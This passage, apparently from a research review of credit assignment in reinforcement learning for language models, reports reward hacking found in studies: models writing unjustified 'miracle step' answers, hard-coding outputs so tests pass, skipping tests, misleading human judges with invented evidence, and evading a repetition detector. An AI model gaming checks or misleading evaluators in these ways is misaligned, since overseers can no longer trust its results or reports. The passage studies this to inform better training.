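Self-Credit has the agent pick out the important turns. When an episode becomes too long for the model's context, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided the key evidence. In successful rollouts, cited turns get extra credit. They get more if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, but the extra credit disappears if a failed rollout also cites a similar turn. In failed rollouts, a turn gets extra blame if failed rollouts cite it repeatedly and successful ones don't.

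SUPO, the closest uniform-credit method in the comparison, also writes summaries. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit reached 47.0 per cent accuracy with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with SUPO's 36.9, and 40.6 with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.1. Applying the same rules to randomly chosen turns gave only 38.6 and 32.5, so the choice of turns seems to matter. However, the test had only 83 questions, so each one changes accuracy by more than a percentage point.

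These weights measure association. If agents look up a certain date only after finding the right lead, that lookup will appear mainly in successful episodes, even if the answer never depended on it.

VETTA trains a second network to predict how the episode will turn out, both before each turn and before each token. The turn predictions set the average credit for a turn, and the token predictions shift credit within it. For example, a turn might have an advantage of 0.3 and two tokens with estimates of 0.6 and 0.2. Those estimates average 0.4, so the tokens get 0.3 + (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.5 and 0.3 + (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.1.

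With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA completed 95.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 per cent for GRPO. The second network uses only the first two layers of a language model. In tests with a smaller model, this network took about 4 per cent of the training time, while a full-depth network took more than a quarter.

The largest gain was on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. When the reward was mainly for solving the puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 29 per cent of the puzzles after training with GRPO and 85 per cent after training with VETTA. When the reward also covered intermediate progress, the success rate rose to 61 per cent with GRPO and fell to 81 per cent with VETTA. A value estimate can drop as soon as the agent makes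 a fatal push, while uniform credit penalises every move in the failed game equally.

VETTA's credit is a proxy too, and only as good as the network's predictions.

### Can a model find the step that mattered?

Yin and colleagues compared the turns the agent cited with the turns in which a search found a key document and, separately, with the turns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled important. Each F1 score below combines the share of cited turns that were in the comparison set with the share of that set that the agent cited. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

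| Turns cited | 32B, key document found | 32B, Claude's choice | 8B, key document found | 8B, Claude's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.8 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 41.3 |
| All of them | 43.1 | 60.1 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Self-Credit's | 59.7 | 71.7 | 58.1 | 69.3 |

The agents did clearly better than chance but missed or wrongly cited many turns. Finding a document is only a rough sign of importance, because the agent may have ignored the document.

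Models seem to be worse at noticing their own mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues had a trained model apply DRACO's criteria to episodes that GPT-5.4 had already judged. The two agreed on 89.4 per cent of 60,689 verdicts, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0 per cent. The model passed 30.4 per cent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed. That comparison used single verdicts without extended reasoning, whereas the self-judge in the training experiment reasoned first and passed a criterion only if three separate verdicts agreed.

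Human annotators looking for the decisive error in a failed run are often unsure of their choice, so their judgments are also an imperfect standard. A firmer test would be to restore the state before the suspected error, replace that one action, and see whether the agent succeeds more often.

The right answer can help identify useful steps. *PBSD* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability the model gives an action with and without the answer in its prompt. If including the answer raises that probability from 10 to 20 per cent, the action probably leads towards the answer, so it gets more credit in a successful episode and less blame in a failed one. This too is a proxy, because it depends on the model's prediction of what an informed agent would do.

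### How much does uniform credit achieve on its own?

The table compares models before reinforcement learning, after training with uniform credit, and after training with separate credit for the steps. The uniform-credit column uses the closest available comparison: SUPO for BrowseComp-Plus, DRACO's criteria without step credit for AppWorld, and GRPO for the rest. BrowseComp is a set of difficult web-research questions, and Tian and colleagues used 300 of them.

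| Task and model size | Before | Uniform credit | Separate credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 7B | 14.8% | 77.6% | 90.2% (GiGPO) |
| WebShop, 7B | 7.8% | 66.1% | 75.2% (GiGPO) |
| AppWorld, 27B | 69.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% (DRACO) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | 10.8% | 36.9% | 47.0% (Self-Credit) |
| BrowseComp, 30B | 29.8% | 32.3% | 35.8% (PBSD) |

In the first four rows, uniform credit accounts for 72 to 86 per cent of the total improvement. These rows include BrowseComp-Plus, where the SUPO agent took about 41 turns per question. In the last row, uniform credit accounts for less than half, although the total improvement there is only 6 points.

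Separate credit could still be important despite these shares, because the last few points are often the hardest to gain. On ALFWorld, GiGPO cut failures by more than half, from 22.4 to 9.8 per cent. The shares also don't show whether uniform credit would catch up with more training. Testing that would take longer runs with equal computing budgets, preferably on models much larger than the largest one here, which has 32 billion parameters.

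## What shortcuts do models learn when only the outcome is judged?

Models trained on outcomes learn to write down answers they haven't derived, to draw garish pictures that an automatic scorer rates highly, and to write programs that pass a few simple tests but fail on other inputs. Dividing credit more accurately among the steps would not remove most of these shortcuts, because the good verdict itself is wrong.

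### Unfair credit and wrong verdicts

In the earlier tax program example, the agent repaired the program, so the passing verdict was correct. The only problem was that uniform credit also rewarded a needless folder listing. Now suppose the agent leaves the faulty line alone and adds code that returns the expected tax for the three invoices in the tests. The tests pass even though the program still gets every other invoice wrong, and uniform credit rewards every step of the rollout because of that mistaken verdict.

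Finer credit can stop rewarding the folder listing but not the code for the three invoices, because that code made the tests pass. Finer credit may even help the model learn such shortcuts sooner. Suppose a model is lost in a competition problem and has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the right answer. It then writes "so x = 1003" without any reason, and 1003 happens to be right. The chance of success jumps to 100 per cent at that line, so an exact estimate gives the line an advantage of +0.9, while uniform credit gives it the same credit as every other line. Both methods have the same average update, but updates based on exact advantages are less noisy.

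A judge who reads the steps would reject the line. But using such a judge changes the verdict as well as how credit is assigned to the steps, and most experiments with process supervision change both at once.

### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls unjustified jumps of this kind miracle steps. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. They collected four solutions to each of 170 competition problems, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training sorted those with right answers but flawed reasoning into six kinds.

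| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, which it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right result after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
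| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case in question | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

One solution can contain several kinds of shortcut. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation for all positive integers. After two guesses failed, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked the pair only for n = 1, and declared it the only solution. Its last check contained a false calculation that didn't affect the answer.

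Leading models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave each question once to four leading models of 2025 and checked the reasoning behind the right answers by hand. It was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, since the researchers picked questions prone to lucky answers. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model often left out steps the annotators needed.

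### Did the model remember the answers?

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the small model give only a final answer to each problem and collected 64 likely candidates. These included the right answer for 33 to 73 per cent of the problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83 per cent for problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent for those with other kinds of flawed positive.

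They think the model had probably memorised some answers from its original training data. It can then jump to a memorised answer when its reasoning fails, even if it can't reconstruct the derivation. They consider three other explanations. The problems might be easy, but by their account the model solves under 20 per cent of them at the first attempt, even with written reasoning. The answers might be easy to guess, but AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including the right one. Or the model might estimate the answer from cues in the question. They doubt this because the candidate answers are widely spread, and because the model did about as well on a set whose answers include formulas and functions.

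The printed candidates fit the last explanation better than the paper suggests. One problem, whose answer is 468, is about a triangle inside a circle of radius 13, and 12 of the 13 candidates shown are multiples of 13. Another is about a game with up to 2,024 tokens. Its answer is 809, and the candidates include 506, 1,012 and 1,518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2,024. The model seems to have combined numbers from the question in plausible ways, which can produce the right answer without having memorized it.

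The gap between 83 and 63 per cent depends on only about 20 cases of miracle steps, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is a correlation. Problems written after the model's training data was collected would test this link more cleanly. Whether or not memorisation is the cause, the model can often produce a right answer without deriving it, and an outcome verdict rewards that.

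### Changing the verdict with a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the check of the final answer with a *rubric reward*. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with requirements such as stating a theorem's conditions or linking each result to the previous ones. A 4-billion-parameter judge model, trained on Gemini's marks, used the scheme to score each solution from 0 to 10.

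The judge detected flawed positives better than an existing step reward model, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.38. A model of the same size given only a description of the six kinds scored 0.55. Even so, 17.6 per cent of the right-answer solutions that the judge gave full marks were flawed.

The main test, like CoT-Pass@K, counted only right answers with sound reasoning. Gemini was the judge, and the model had 1,024 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, this verified success rate was 26.7 per cent after training on final answers and 62.6 per cent after training on rubrics. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

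The overall improvement in reasoning was smaller than these figures suggest. The human annotators found flawed reasoning in 38 per cent of right answers after training on final answers, and in 33 per cent after training on rubrics. The count of miracle steps relies on Gemini's labels and leaves out solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so it excludes the flaws that the rubric can't catch.

Gemini's occasional mistakes may also have raised both models' verified success rates. It passed 9 of the 304 solutions that people found flawed, or 3 per cent. At that rate, a problem with 20 flawed solutions that reached the right answer and no sound ones would have about a 45 per cent chance of being wrongly counted as verified.

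The experiment is still good evidence about the cause of miracle steps, because Mang and colleagues changed only the reward. The rubric gives the whole solution a single score, as the final-answer check does. They trained both versions with PPO, which already uses a value network to adjust the credit of individual tokens. A better verdict therefore removed most of the miracle steps without finer credit assignment. The researchers didn't train a version on Gemini's direct judgments, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's skill as a grader.

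### Pictures that please the scorer

In image generation, the verdict usually comes from a reward model, and a generator can exploit whatever that model overlooks. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used different rewards to train copies of Janus-Pro, which builds pictures from tokens. A copy trained on HPS, a model of human preferences, produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. A copy trained on an object detector drew simple scenes with easily recognised objects, and its aesthetic scores fell. Every copy also drew distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and people with extra limbs.

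The researchers then tested the scorers on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such defects. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. An aesthetic scorer rated it higher in only 84, and the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143. Training a generator on these scorers therefore does little to discourage the defects.

Hong and colleagues built another scorer by using about 200 example pictures to search for the best wording for prompting a vision-language model about defects. It scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the pairs. Adding it to HPS during training raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Again, this changed what the verdict measured but not how credit was assigned.

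### Does finer credit make exploitation worse?

*DenseGRPO* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of credit in image generation, because it keeps Flow-GRPO's reward for the finished picture but credits each denoising step separately. The table compares the two methods on three training goals. DeQA is an automatic score for image quality that neither method trained on.

| Training goal | Score on the goal: uniform credit | Score on the goal: step credit | DeQA: uniform credit | DeQA: step credit |
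|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects (GenEval) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Correct text | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

With finer credit, every goal score rose and every DeQA score fell. The untrained model's DeQA score was 4.07. *DenseGRPO* suggests that the more precise signal may also make the model more likely to overfit the reward model, as one would expect if the flaw is in the verdict. Other measures were mixed. For example, when the goal was human preference, the aesthetic score rose from 5.92 to 6.35.

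The comparison has two weaknesses. DenseGRPO also changes the amount of random noise at each step, so credit isn't the only difference. Its models had also reached a higher reward when they were tested, so some of the lost quality may come from further optimization. Flow-GRPO's image quality might have fallen just as far if training had continued until it reached 0.97 on GenEval. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares models at equal reward to avoid this problem, because exploitation "intensifies over the course of optimization".

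The update rule also affects shortcut learning. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes models rewarded for correct text that filled more and more of the picture with text, until the scene and the variety between pictures collapsed. The paper attributes this to GRPO's clip, which had stopped limiting the updates properly. With a corrected clip, the text improved and the pictures remained about as good as the original model's.

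### Answers that persuade people

People can also approve wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The reward came from a model of human judgments. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes per question to decide whether the model's answer was right.

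When a model was trained with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often than before, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 70 per cent after. The trained model invented evidence or chose it selectively, and its arguments were more consistent even when they were false.

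A later examination of the code weakens this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

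Chandna and colleagues attribute the original exploitation entirely to the missing text, but one of their experiments doesn't support this. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore explain the large gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning must explain why accuracy stopped falling. They also tested only one of the original study's three settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

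*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. On that view, the study shows what happens when a judge can't check the facts, so it is weak evidence about training in which the judge can. The study also didn't compare ways of assigning credit.

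### Programs that pass the tests

The shortcut is easier to define in the programming half of the same 2024 study. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had noticed that people check a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, out of an average of 34. Ten students then had up to ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

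After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that passed the full set of tests barely rose. The students' error rate increased from 31 to 46 per cent. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that passed the students' own tests, and its code was harder to read. Chandna and colleagues found that the training program had cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

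OpenAI described cruder shortcuts in 2025. One of its reasoning models learned, while training on coding tasks, to end the program before all the tests had run and to skip tests.

More precise credit would not help in either case. Suppose a program needs an extra line to handle negative numbers, and neither of the two tests uses a negative number. The program passes with or without the line, so the line's true advantage is zero. No number of continuations will reveal that the line is useful, but a test with a negative number would.

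### Step rewards can be exploited too

Scoring the steps to avoid these problems has difficulties of its own. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, lists step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a policy will learn to exploit a learned step scorer, which then takes extra resources to retrain.

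Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied the exploitation with a method called PURE. They trained a step reward model on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used it to train language models on mathematics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores. PURE instead gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps.

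Suppose a solution starts with three harmless lines about how to approach the problem, followed by two wrong calculations:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | +0.9 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Choose a method | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Plan the calculation | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| First wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Second wrong calculation | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

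The sum encourages the planning and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. A solution that stopped after the third line would score even higher, with a total of 2.7. A sum of positive scores can also reward padding, as with *Math-Shepherd*'s value estimates, but Cheng and colleagues saw models learn the behaviour in the table, writing about their approach without solving anything. Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30 per cent, below the untrained model's 39.5.

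With the minimum, training was stable for much longer, and the best saved version of the model reached 49.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 for the best version rewarded only for final answers. It also needed about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. But after 270 updates, the step-trained model's answers got rapidly worse while its step scores kept rising. It had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all.

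Using the minimum step score removes the reward for extra steps but discourages further steps, since each one could score low. Cheng and colleagues blame the step reward model, which scores each line without information about whether more lines will follow. A polite remark contains no mistake, so it scores well. The best remedy they found was to check the final answers on a tenth of the problems and keep the step rewards on all of them, which raised the average to 53.3 per cent.

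Checking answers wasn't a complete safeguard either. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer, so the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

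### Testing whether uniform credit is to blame

An experiment can show that uniform credit causes a shortcut only if it keeps the verdict the same and changes how credit is divided among the steps. Comparisons within TACO and DRACO did this for agents, and separate credit raised success on the main tests by about 2 and 3 percentage points. They didn't count shortcuts, so they show that uniform credit can lower performance but not that it causes exploitation. PURE applied two rules, the sum and the minimum, to the same step scores, and the choice of rule changed how soon the model exploited them. However, the two rules also give a whole solution different totals, so they differ in what they reward as well as in how they divide the reward among steps.

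Mang and colleagues' setup could be used to test directly whether uniform credit causes miracle steps. Researchers would train four versions of the model, combining each verdict (final answer or rubric) with each kind of credit (uniform or advantages estimated from continuations). Annotators would then count miracle steps in versions with the same accuracy. If uniform credit causes miracle steps, estimated advantages should reduce them even when the verdict covers only the final answer. The calculation with "so x = 1003" implies instead that more precise credit would teach the model to jump to the answer sooner, and that only the rubric would discourage this.
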